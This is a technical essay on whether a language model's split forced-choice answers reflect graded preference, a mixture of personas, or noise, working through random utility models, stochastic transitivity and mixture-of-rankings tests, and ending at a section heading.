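# Reading Split Choices in Language Models: Graded Preference, Persona Mixture or Noise

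## What a 70–30 split is and three ways to read it

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The software around the network usually picks the next piece at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Anyone who wants to know what a model values, or whether it values anything, has to decide how to interpret that variation.

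Researchers often use a forced choice, a question the model must answer by naming one of the listed options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes, labelled them A and B, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. Their 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. In most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, pooled the answers from both orders, and took the share choosing each option as the model's preference.

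Suppose a model chooses between a kayak and a horse a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, and picks the kayak 70 times. Its choice probability, the chance that it picks one option over the other under a stated prompt and sampling settings, is then about 70%. A person who took the kayak seven times in ten would probably like kayaks a little more than horses, and the same may be true of the model. But the model might also be enacting different characters on different occasions, each with a firm view. Or the variation might have nothing to do with kayaks and horses.

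### How the split arises

Models handle text in units called tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model picks each token. The network processes the prompt and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the paper's toy example, four candidate tokens with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 get probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Each token is assigned a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and the software generates a pseudo-random number in that interval and picks the token whose share contains it.

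Only two tokens, A and B, matter much in the kayak question. If A's logit exceeds B's by 0.85, the odds favor A by *e* to the power 0.85, or about 2.3 to 1, which is a 70–30 split. Random numbers below 0.70 produce the kayak and the rest produce the horse. Settings such as temperature, which rescales the logits before the draw, can sharpen or flatten the split without changing the network.

Hydari and Iqbal explain that a pass through the network is deterministic when the text, the weights and the numerical conditions are the same. A hundred one-letter answers therefore come from repeating one computation a hundred times, and the kayak answers differ from the horse answers only in the random number used to sample the letter. There is a small exception on commercial servers, which process many users' prompts together in batches, because the make-up of a batch can slightly change the arithmetic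 and therefore the logits. This can flip the answer when two tokens nearly tie and the software always takes the top one, but it barely changes a 70–30 split under ordinary sampling.

If the model reasons before it answers, the split can arise earlier in the text. The software draws each token of the reasoning, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so an early draw can alter everything that follows. Suppose the reasoning focuses on the cost of feeding a horse in 70 runs and on the pleasure of owning one in the other 30. By the time the model reaches the final letter, it may give 99% probability to one answer in the first group and 99% to the other answer in the second. The total is still about 70–30, but a draw several sentences earlier largely determined the answer in each run.

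### Graded preference

On the graded-preference reading, the size of the split reflects how much more a single chooser values one option than the other. A 55–45 split would mean the chooser is nearly indifferent, a 95–5 split would mean it has a strong preference, and a 70–30 split would fall somewhere between.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) makes this reading precise by showing that drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to a random utility model. In that model, which comes from economics, each option's value receives a random shock at every choice, and the option with the highest total is chosen. The logits correspond to the underlying values, and temperature sets the size of the shocks. Economists who study people have to estimate those values from choices, but with an open model they can be read directly. The 0.85 would be the amount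 by which the kayak's logit exceeds the horse's.

The equivalence alone does not show that a model's choices reflect utility, because it holds for every token a model produces, including the choice between "rain" and "showers" in a weather report, where nobody would speak of utility. Buchanan and Foster say that the conditions for a stable preference do not follow from the architecture, and they treat them as restrictions to test. When they had models choose between financial assets, the models ranked the assets consistently. But moving an option within the menu could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a third asset that was plainly worse than the others could change the strength of preference between the first two. The order of the options was much more stable than the size of the gaps between them. This is a problem for the graded reading of a 70–30 split, which is a claim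 about the size of a gap.

### Persona mixture

A persona is a character that the model can enact. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the word only for dispositional profiles that are stable and recognisable on different occasions, and that can be interpreted as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They discuss two accounts of how models come to have personas. On the simulator view, a network that has learned to continue all kinds of text can continue it as a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist, depending on the context. On the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, later training makes the model more likely to enact one character, the helpful assistant, though it can still enact the others.

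According to the persona-mixture reading, different samples express different personas, each with its own preferences. In the simplest case, one character always takes the kayak and appears in 70% of samples, while another always takes the horse and appears in the rest, so neither has a weak preference. Other mixtures can produce the same split. For example, two equally common characters could pick the kayak 90% and 50% of the time.

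Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, defend a similar reading. Models learn from text by millions of authors whose values conflict, and then from the feedback of many annotators who may not agree either. They suggest that a model may therefore be more like a parliament than a single agent, with several internally consistent rankings behind its choices. A ranking is much less than a persona, since it has no beliefs or traits attached, so evidence for several rankings is not yet evidence for several personas. Chawla and colleagues also claim only that models behave as if their choices came from several rankings.

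How sampling works also limits the persona-mixture reading. When the answer is a single letter, the network performs the same computation every time, so characters cannot take turns. A persona mixture would have to exist within that computation, with the 70% being a weighted average of what different characters would say. When the model reasons first, characters can alternate from one run to the next, because a few early tokens may determine which one is speaking.

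### Noise

On the third reading, the split is noise, meaning variation in answers that carries no information about how the language model values the options. Economists also use "noise" for the random shocks in a random utility model, but a split produced by those shocks does carry such information, because it gets closer to even as the two values get closer.

Researchers sometimes assume one reading without testing it. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) attributes the variability in a model's choices to "sampling noise, rather than stable, structural differences in preferences across agents". It therefore does not fit a statistical model with varying preferences, because it studies one language model in one setting and not a population. But on the persona-mixture reading, one language model in one setting could behave like a population.

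Noise alone can't explain a 70–30 split. If nothing about the kayak or the horse affects the answer, and the model treats both labels and both positions alike, then swapping the options changes nothing, so each must come up half the time. A 70–30 split requires either a bias toward a label or position, or a preference that noise partly hides.

The obvious bias is towards a letter or a position. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference it often favoured "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and chose the car over $1,000. If the kayak is always option A, a model that answers "A" 70% of the time out of habit gives the same result as one that chooses the kayak 70% of the time because of what it is. Researchers can separate the two by showing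 each pair in both orders, which is called counterbalancing. A model with only the letter habit will then choose the kayak 70% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, for an average of 50%.

Mazeika and colleagues describe always picking "A" as a learned way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that utility models fit better after averaging over both orders of the options. I would expect the same improvement if the language model simply had a constant bias towards "A".

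A push that adds 0.85 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities) turns a 50–50 split into 70–30, but a 95–5 split only into 98–2. Its effect would therefore show up mainly where the preference was already weak. On either account, GPT-4o values $3,000 and the car about equally.

A model can also be biased towards a particular word, and counterbalancing does not remove that bias. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that when models had to produce "0" or "1" with equal probability, all but one favoured "1". In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1 simulated a fair coin well in Chinese, with a 54–46 split, but badly in French and Spanish. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that most models that claimed to be choosing at random between social groups favoured a particular group. Saying that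 a model chose at random therefore doesn't fully explain a split, since its random choices are often biased. One simple check is to ask which option the model would rather give up. If it prefers kayaks to horses, it should now answer "horse", but if it is biased towards the word "kayak", it should still answer "kayak".

Noise can also dilute a real preference. Chawla and colleagues allow for this because models often refuse to choose, or announce that they are picking at random. In their formula the model flips a fair coin with probability α and otherwise follows its preference. If the preference picks the kayak with probability *q*, the kayak's total share is

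α/2 + (1 − α)*q*.

If 60% of the answers are coin flips and the other 40% are firm choices of the kayak, the kayak gets 30% + 40% = 70%. If 20% are coin flips, *q* has to be 75%, and if none are, *q* is 70%, which is the graded reading again. Coin flips cannot make up more than 60% of the answers, because then even a perfectly firm preference would give the kayak less than 70%. The noise reading therefore covers two very different models, one with no view about kayaks and one with a settled view that shows in fewer than half of its answers.

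Uncertainty about facts is a fourth source of splits. A model may be uncertain about whether the recipient lives near water, but not about how much a kayak would benefit someone who does.

### Why one split is not enough

Each reading has at least one quantity that one can adjust, and a single split supplies a single number to adjust it to.

| Source of the split | One way to get 70–30 |
|---|---|
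| Graded preference | One chooser values the kayak more, by 0.85 in log-odds |
| Persona mixture | 70% of samples express a firm kayak-chooser, 30% a firm horse-chooser |
| Noise with a bias | No preference, and a push of 0.85 towards "A" or towards the word "kayak" |
| Noise over a firm preference | 60% coin flips, 40% firm choices of the kayak |
| Doubt about facts | The recipient lives near water in 70% of the reasoned answers, and the choice follows from that |

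More samples would not show which explanation is right. Seven kayaks in ten answers are compatible with a true choice probability anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and a thousand answers would narrow that to within three points of 70%. But all five rows of the table predict 70%, so the extra precision rules out none of them. The order of the answers doesn't help either, because in fresh conversations each answer is an independent draw with a 70% chance of the kayak, whether the cause is a weak preference or a character that changes from one conversation to the next. Any given sequence of answers is as likely in one case as in the other, so no statistic computed from the list can distinguish them.

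A single split can't separate these readings, so one has to vary the options, the sampling settings, the wording, or what came earlier in the conversation. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) gave a model called Jev complaints to decide, each rewritten in 36 versions by two other language models. Scoring the same text twice moved Jev's probabilities by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reversing the order of the options moved them by 0.058. Two paraphrases differed by 0.091 if they shared a persona and by 0.092 if they did not (the personas belong to the people complaining, not to Jev). The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47% of the variance within a complaint, while option order and inference noise together accounted for 12%.

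Even a large set of comparisons can leave some ambiguity. Chawla and colleagues concede that their method does not distinguish several hidden rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

### What depends on the answer

Much work on model values fits a utility score to each outcome and treats the scores as facts about the model. If the splits reflect graded preference, the scores describe a single chooser, and we can reasonably ask how it would choose between a new pair of options. If the splits come from a persona mixture, the scores combine the preferences of several personas, much as an election result combines votes. If the model favors one answer letter and researchers haven't counterbalanced the options, the scores partly reflect the format of the questionnaire.

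The readings also differ in whether one reply predicts the next. Suppose a user asks the kayak question twice in one conversation, ignoring any tendency of the model to repeat itself. If the model is a single graded chooser, the two answers agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it takes on one of two firm characters for the whole conversation, they always agree. This matters to users because, as Chawla and colleagues point out, a user receives only one sampled response. Someone who asks for advice once may get a committed kayaker or a committed rider, and never see the mild preference that the average suggests.

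If a 70–30 split comes from a mixture of two characters with firm preferences, the 70–30 preference belongs to neither of them, and it is unclear whose it would be. Beckmann and Butlin ask whether a language model's mental states, if it has any, would belong to the model as a whole, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a persona. They ask this partly because nobody can work out whether language models deserve welfare protections without first identifying what there is to protect.

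## Theory: what each reading predicts about pairwise choices

Every reading can explain a split on one pair, but they differ in what splits on two pairs imply about a third. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse 70% of the time, and a horse over a bicycle 70% of the time. If the model is a single chooser with graded preferences, the standard formula predicts that it will pick the kayak over the bicycle 84% of the time. If it has a firm ranking and makes random slips, it will do so 70% of the time. If it enacts several characters, each with a firm ranking, any rate from 40% to 100% is possible, so the model can pick the bicycle more often than the kayak even though every character is consistent.

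Psychologists and economists worked out these predictions for people, whose answers to the same question also vary. A, B and C stand for the kayak, the horse and the bicycle, whichever letters the prompt gives them. P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B after counterbalancing. The formulas use only these probabilities, so they apply whether a model changes character from run to run or averages several characters inside one computation.

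### One scale with noise

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a fixed score *u* and sets

P(A,B) = exp *u*(A) / (exp *u*(A) + exp *u*(B)),

where exp *x* means *e* to the power *x*. The odds of A over B are then exp(*u*(A) − *u*(B)), so the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. Gaps add up, so two 70–30 splits, with a gap of 0.85 each, put A above C by 1.69, which is odds of 5.4 to 1, or 84%. The model has no freedom here, because the first two splits fix the third.

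Luce's version replaces each score with a positive strength, *v* = exp *u*, and covers menus of any size. An option's share is its strength divided by the total strength on the menu. Strengths of 7 and 3 give the kayak and the horse their 70–30 split. Adding a second, equally good kayak makes the strengths 7, 7 and 3, and the horse's share falls from 30% to 18%. With a mixture of firm characters, the horse would keep its 30%, because the kayak-lovers would divide themselves between the two kayaks and the horse-lovers would still choose the horse.

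In a Thurstonian model, each option's value is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the option with the highest draw wins. With independent draws,

P(A,B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If every option has the same σ, a 70–30 split needs a gap of 0.74σ between the means, and two such gaps put A over C at 85%. That is one point away from Bradley–Terry, so these three pairs would hardly tell the two models apart.

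Both models belong to a larger family, in which each option has a fixed value and receives independent noise from the same distribution as every other option. For this family P(A,B) depends only on the gap *u*(A) − *u*(B). It rises as the gap widens, and it equals one half when the gap is zero. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) ≥ *u*(C). The gap between A and C is therefore at least as wide as either of the other two, and so

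P(A,C) ≥ max( P(A,B), P(B,C) ).

This condition is strong stochastic transitivity. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, so a clear violation refutes the whole family, and Chawla and colleagues use it for that purpose. They write that all random utility models satisfy the condition. That is true of the family they define, which has independent and identically distributed noise, but not of random utility models in general.

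Unequal variances are enough to break it. Give A, B and C means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. A has the highest average, but its value swings so widely that it often falls below both of the others:

- P(A,B) = Φ(1/3.00) = 63%
- P(B,C) = Φ(1/0.14), or nearly 100%
- P(A,C) = Φ(2/3.00) = 75%

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be nearly 100%. This example fails that condition even though it has only one chooser, with one ordering of the averages. Failing the strong condition is therefore weak evidence for several characters, because a single chooser who is much less settled about some options than others will fail it too.

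A milder condition, weak stochastic transitivity, still holds if the distributions are normal. It requires that if P(A,B) ≥ ½ and P(B,C) ≥ ½, then P(A,C) ≥ ½. With normal distributions, A beats B at least half the time exactly when A's mean is at least as high as B's, so the majority choices follow the order of the means. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, credit the result to Halff.

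A sharper bound is also possible. The gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, and the standard deviation of the difference between A and C is at most the sum of the standard deviations for the other two pairs. The ratio of gap to standard deviation for A and C is therefore at least the smaller of the other two ratios, so P(A,C) is at least the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C). If A is chosen over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, A must be chosen over C at least 70% of the time, whatever the variances and even if the noise in one option's value is correlated with the noise in another's.

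### A fixed ranking with random slips

Another tradition treats the preference as fixed and puts all the variation down to error. In the simplest version, associated with Harless and Camerer, the chooser has one ranking and slips at a constant rate ε:

P(A,B) = 1 − ε if A ranks above B, and ε if it ranks below.

If a model follows a firm ranking but decides a share α of its choices by fair coin flip, the result is equivalent to a slip rate of ε = α/2. Under this reading, a 70–30 split implies coin flips on 60% of choices, or equivalently a slip rate of 30%.

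In this theory, the slip rate doesn't depend on what is at stake, so a model that picks the horse over the kayak 30% of the time should also pick an asteroid strike over the kayak 30% of the time. That would be an implausible account of any model that reliably refuses the asteroid. Regenwetter and colleagues accept this approach for people who answer very consistently, but find it unsatisfying when error rates approach 50%. They note that one such study, by Sopher and Gigliotti, had to allow error rates above 25%.

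A looser version caps the slip rate but lets it vary from pair to pair. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines two such models. The weak utility model requires at least half the choices on every pair to agree with one fixed ranking, and the high certainty model requires at least nine-tenths. A 70–30 split can fit the first model but not the second. Fitting the first is equivalent to satisfying weak stochastic transitivity, so a graded chooser can also fit it, and the fit does not show how far apart the options are.

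### A probability distribution over rankings

The remaining approach drops the single ranking. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, proposed it as an alternative to the two main error models of the time, and showed that the same theory of choice can make very different predictions depending on where the randomness enters. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, describes the central assumption. Each individual has a set of preference orderings and a probability for each one, and every decision follows an ordering drawn at random from that set. In symbols,

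P(A,B) = the sum of *p*(R) over all rankings R that place A above B.

Three options can be ranked in six ways, so the model has six probabilities, which add up to one. The persona-mixture reading fits this formula if each character has one ranking and *p*(R) is the share of samples in which the character with ranking R answers.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the formula with a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places, three times a week. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim wonders whether she is irrational, but she explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and that she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays.

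With the three places as A, B and C, her rankings are ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. She ranks A above B on Monday and Friday, B above C on Monday and Wednesday, and C above A on Wednesday and Friday. She therefore makes each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time, although her preferences are consistent on each day. This is a version of Condorcet's paradox, the eighteenth-century discovery that majority voting among consistent voters can produce a cycle. Chawla and colleagues credit May (1954) with extending it to preferences that vary at random.

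The adviser breaks weak stochastic transitivity, so none of the single-scale models can describe her. But she is one person with one aim, and only her circumstances change, so several rankings do not prove that there are several characters. A language model with fixed values could produce the same kind of cycle if its reasoning sometimes assumed that the recipient lives near water and sometimes that there is a paddock behind the house.

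A distribution over rankings has limits too. Take any single ranking and consider three statements: A is above B, B is above C, and C is above A. At most two can be true, because all three together would make a circle. Averaging over rankings cannot raise that maximum, so

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

Under a mixture of consistent characters, the triangle inequality limits the choice rates around a three-way cycle, P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A), to a sum of at most 2. Regenwetter and colleagues write this as P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1, which is equivalent because P(C,A) = 1 − P(A,C). The three rates can therefore average at most two-thirds, and those of Jim's adviser average exactly that. Three 70–30 splits around the cycle add up to 2.1, so no mixture of consistent characters can produce them.

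Adding noise within each character usually doesn't push the sum above 2. A character who flips coins contributes 1.5. A character whose values receive random shocks still ranks the options consistently on every draw, so it contributes at most 2. But errors that depend on the pair can push the sum higher. In the same story, another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so this adviser can't be choosing by distance either, wherever he teaches. His choices still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and one fixed ranking would fit them if he slipped on 10% of the first two comparisons and 30% of the third. It would be odd for slips to be most common on the pair with the widest gap, but a language model with a verbal habit about that pair might behave that way.

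Ties can also cause violations of the triangle inequality. A forced choice doesn't allow the answer "I don't mind", so, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out, the mixture model assumes a strict ranking, with no indifference. Someone who is indifferent between all three options and settles each pair by habit could produce a perfect cycle without having a cyclical preference. A violation therefore rules out strict rankings with well-behaved noise, but it doesn't rule out consistent values.

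If the choice probabilities for all the pairs are treated as the coordinates of a point, a single ranking gives a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Mixtures of rankings fill in the solid shape between these corners, called the linear ordering polytope, which has 120 corners for five options. For up to five options, a set of probabilities comes from some mixture exactly when it satisfies the triangle inequalities and P(A,B) + P(B,A) = 1 for each pair. With six or more options, probabilities can satisfy all these conditions even though no mixture can produce them.

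### How the conditions relate

Researchers have often tested transitivity with the wrong condition. In 1969, Tversky showed people every pair from a set of five gambles 20 times each, and counted one gamble as preferred when a person chose it more than half the time. He found majority cycles and concluded that people could have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues object that Jim's adviser produces just such a cycle. They add that a later reanalysis with a corrected statistical test found only one of Tversky's violations significant. When they applied the test for mixtures to 107 data sets from groups of people, 12 fell outside the polytope. Only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

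In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) apply both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model to language models, and stress that neither condition implies the other. Jim's adviser, for example, passes the triangle inequality but fails weak stochastic transitivity, while the other adviser does the reverse.

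Strong stochastic transitivity directly implies weak stochastic transitivity, and it also implies the triangle inequality. To see the second, suppose A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. The strong condition then makes P(A,C) at least as large as P(A,B), so P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) is at most P(B,C), which is at most 1. Since P(C,A) = 1 − P(A,C), this means P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) is at most 2. The reverse sum, P(B,A) + P(C,B) + P(A,C), is also at most 2, because the first two terms are each at most one half and the third is at most 1.

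The original question, about a kayak that beats a horse 70–30 and a horse that beats a bicycle 70–30, now has these answers:

| Model | How often the kayak beats the bicycle |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 84% |
| Thurstone, equal variances | 85% |
| Thurstone, any variances | 70% or more |
| Any independent, identical noise on one scale | 70% or more |
| Fixed ranking with a constant slip rate | exactly 70% |
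| Any distribution over rankings | 40% or more |

The 40% comes from the triangle inequality, and a mixture of 40% ABC, 30% BCA and 30% CAB reaches it. A result of 55% would rule out every model in the table except the last. A result of 30% would rule out all of them, leaving pair-specific habits, ties or an actual cycle in the model's values as possible explanations. A result of 84% would seem to support the graded reading, but it would rule out only the constant slip rate.

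### Different mechanisms with the same rates

A mixture can reproduce that 84% exactly. Suppose 56% of samples come from a character that always ranks the options ABC, 14% from one that always ranks them ACB, 14% from one that always ranks them BAC, and 16% from one that always ranks them CBA. Then A beats B in 56 + 14 = 70% of samples, B beats C in 56 + 14 = 70%, and A beats C in 56 + 14 + 14 = 84%. The mixture matches the Bradley–Terry chooser on every pair, even though none of the four characters has a weak preference.

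Every random utility model is also a distribution over rankings, because each draw of the values puts the options in some order. A Bradley–Terry chooser with random shocks and a mixture of characters with fixed rankings can therefore produce the same choice probabilities. Tests of pairwise rates can show that independent, identical noise on one scale is not enough to explain the choices, but they cannot rule out a mixture of characters in favor of a graded chooser.

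Pairwise choices can also fail to distinguish a mixture of characters from noise. Suppose one character ranks the options ABC, another ranks them CBA, and each appears in half the samples. They disagree about every pair, so every pair comes out at 50–50. A model that flips a fair coin or is exactly indifferent gives the same result. This holds for any number of options, as long as the second character's ranking is the reverse of the first's.

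If the ABC character appears in 70% of samples and the character with the reverse ranking in 30%, every pair splits 70–30 in favor of the option that ABC ranks higher. A fixed ranking with a 30% slip rate produces the same splits, and so does a firm preference when 60% of choices are replaced by coin flips. Averaging over all pairs can't distinguish these accounts because they predict the same split for every pair.

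Counting cycles instead of measuring rates doesn't solve this problem. In one common design, which May (1954) also used, each person makes every comparison once, and the researcher counts the people whose answers form a cycle. A language model could repeat this exercise many times, with each question in a fresh conversation. If it drew a new ranking for each question in the proportions of Jim's adviser, three answers would form a cycle in one direction with probability (2/3)³ and in the other with probability (1/3)³. The total is one round in three, the highest rate that any distribution over rankings can produce with independent draws. Coin flips produce a cycle in one round out of four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) conclude that a small number of cycles doesn't prove that a chooser has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes, since random procedures also give consistent answers most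 of the time.

The number of cycles can also be misleading, because reversing a single answer can create one cycle or many. Regenwetter and colleagues take a consistent ranking of 102 items and reverse one comparison. This creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, and a hundred if they are at opposite ends of the ranking.

### Sweetening the weaker option

A researcher can also improve one of the two options instead of adding a third. Suppose the horse comes with a saddle worth 0.4 in log-odds. For a graded chooser who follows Bradley–Terry, the kayak's lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.45, and the split moves from 70–30 to about 61–39. If the answers instead come from two firm characters, one who would choose the kayak over any horse with a saddle and one who already wanted the horse, the saddle changes neither one's choice and the split stays at 70–30. To have an 80% chance of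 detecting a drop from 70% to 61% at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs about 430 answers with the saddle and 430 without.

Other sources of a 70–30 split make predictions too:

| Source of the 70–30 split | Kayak's share once the horse has a saddle |
|---|---|
| One graded chooser with a gap of 0.85 | 61% |
| No preference between kayak and horse, and a push of 0.85 towards the word "kayak" | 61% |
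| Two equally common characters who pick the kayak 90% and 50% of the time | 63% |
| One firm kayak-chooser (70%) and one firm horse-chooser (30%) | 70% |
| A firm preference for the kayak, with coin flips 60% of the time | 70% |

A shift therefore shows that the model places some value on saddles and that something in it is close enough to the balance point for a saddle to matter. It doesn't show that the original 0.85 measured a preference, because a split caused by verbal bias could shift in the same way. If the split doesn't change, the researcher must first rule out the possibility that the model places no value on saddles. Measuring how far the saddle shifts choices between the horse and other goods would help.

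Larger bonuses can distinguish some of the accounts that the saddle cannot. If the horse comes with a million dollars, enough to win over any character, the firm kayak-chooser switches and the kayak's share drops from 70% to zero. In the coin-flipping model, the firm preference also switches, but the coin flips continue, so the kayak keeps a 30% share. Choices that persist despite an overwhelming bonus are a good sign of noise, provided the model has understood the offer.

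The contrast between a graded chooser and firm characters is harder to keep up, because real characters might have different breaking points. Suppose every character is firm in the sense that it takes the kayak whenever the bonus on the horse is below its personal threshold, and takes the horse whenever the bonus is above it. Characters with a threshold below zero prefer the horse from the start. The kayak's share at a bonus of *b* is then simply the share of characters whose threshold exceeds *b*. If the thresholds follow a standard logistic distribution centered on 0.85, that share is

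1 / (1 + exp(*b* − 0.85)),

which is the Bradley–Terry curve. It gives 70% with no bonus, 61% with a bonus of 0.4 and 50% with a bonus of 0.85. The nine points that the saddle moves are the characters whose thresholds lie between 0 and 0.4. Each of them switches completely, and nobody wavers. More bonuses would trace the curve in more detail, and a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop would count against a single graded chooser with smooth noise. A smooth curve fits both accounts equally well.

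McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove a much more general result of this kind. Their mixed logit model averages Luce's formula over a population of choosers with different tastes:

P(*i*) = ∫ [ exp(*x*ᵢα) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼα) ] *G*(dα).

Here *x*ᵢ lists the features of option *i*, α lists the weights that one chooser puts on those features, and *G* is the distribution of weights in the population. If *G* contains only a few sets of weights, the result is a latent class model, in which each class can stand for one character. McFadden and Train show that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit model can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired.

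That makes the model very useful for predicting choices but rather poor for explaining what produces them. McFadden and Train themselves allow the mixing to be read either as real variation in tastes or merely as a flexible way to approximate choice probabilities. A good fit with three classes doesn't establish that three distinct sets of tastes exist. The theorem also doesn't specify how many classes a good approximation needs or guarantee that the data will identify them.

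A choice between a horse with a saddle and the same horse without one does separate the firm characters with spread-out thresholds from the Bradley–Terry chooser. All the characters want the saddle, so they should choose the saddled horse every time. If the saddle is worth 0.4, Bradley–Terry predicts only a 60% chance of choosing it, because the model adds a separate random shock to each horse's value.

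A model that chose the saddled horse over the plain one 99% of the time would also break strong stochastic transitivity. It picks the kayak over the saddled horse 61% of the time, so it should pick the kayak over the plain horse at least 99% of the time, but it does so only 70% of the time. None of these choices is irrational. A horse is easier to compare with a better-equipped horse than with a kayak. Data sets that mix easy and hard comparisons will produce violations like this one even if the model has no hidden characters.

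Economists have run the corresponding test on people, using pairs of gambles in which one is plainly better. Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, gave participants each problem twice. The model that adds noise to the comparison of values predicted more choices of the worse gamble than people made. The model that draws at random from a set of rankings predicted none, but people made a few. The model with a constant slip rate generally performed poorly. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted combinations of these models to two groups of 46 people, who each made 90 pairwise choices. The best combination drew rankings at random and added an occasional slip. It is a reasonable starting point for language models, though people choosing gambles are at best a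 loose guide to them.

Even this test concerns the form of the randomness more than the number of choosers. A single chooser whose enthusiasm for horses goes up and down would also take the saddle every time, because the same mood applies to both horses. To distinguish one changeable chooser from several characters, we would need to know how long a state lasts and what else changes with it, and rates for separate pairs contain neither. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that a chooser samples from the mixture anew at each choice. This assumption affects how probabilities are combined in McFadden and Train's formula for a series of choices. If the same weights α persist through the series, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the separate answers for each chooser, then averages over choosers. This makes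 the answers depend on each other even when the rate for every single pair stays the same.

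## Repeated sampling and fitted utility scores

Most studies of model preferences estimate choice probabilities by asking the same question several times and counting the answers. They then fit one score per option to the counts. *Utility Engineering* set the pattern, and later studies have copied its prompt, its statistical model and often its interpretation.

### From answers to scores

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models. The 500 outcomes they used make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so they started with a random selection, fitted a first set of scores, and used those to choose the next pairs. They favored pairs of outcomes with close scores and few comparisons so far, and fitted the scores again after each batch.

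They sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Other temperatures barely changed the average scores. When the answer is a single letter, all ten samples estimate the same probability. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reuses the prompt and adds a version in which the model reasons first, so the reasoning before the letter can differ in each of the ten runs.

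A program then fits a Thurstonian model to the pooled shares. It gives each outcome a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and adjusts all thousand numbers until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. A 70–30 split between the kayak and the horse implies that the gap between their means is 0.52 times √(σ(kayak)² + σ(horse)²). That pair alone isn't enough to distinguish a small gap between steady values from a large gap between erratic ones.

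Splits on other pairs help to estimate σ. Suppose the kayak's mean is three units above the bicycle's, and the bicycle has a σ of 1. If the kayak's σ is also 1, it should win 98% of the time, but if its σ is 4, it should win only 77%. An outcome therefore gets a large σ when its splits are closer to even than expected from the gaps between means.

### What the fitted variance can stand for

On the graded reading, a large σ means that one chooser is unsettled about the outcome, while on the persona-mixture reading it means that the characters disagree about it. The mixture produces exactly the Thurstonian formula when the characters' values for each outcome are normally distributed and their values for different outcomes are unrelated. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) uses one definition of random utility for both a population of different choosers and a Thurstonian chooser.

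Noise can also inflate σ, because random answers pull an outcome's splits towards 50–50. Some of this noise comes from how answers are scored. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the elicitation, gives half a vote to each option whenever it can't parse an answer. An outcome that a model often refuses to discuss would then have a large variance, however the model values it. Uncertainty about facts could have the same effect, since "You receive a car" might mean a new car or a wreck.

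Researchers can also omit the separate variances. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits 12,500 comparisons among 500 items with σ set to 1. Because this makes the noise identical for every option, the model must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If some outcomes produce more erratic answers, the fit can account for this only by shifting the means.

### What a good fit rules out

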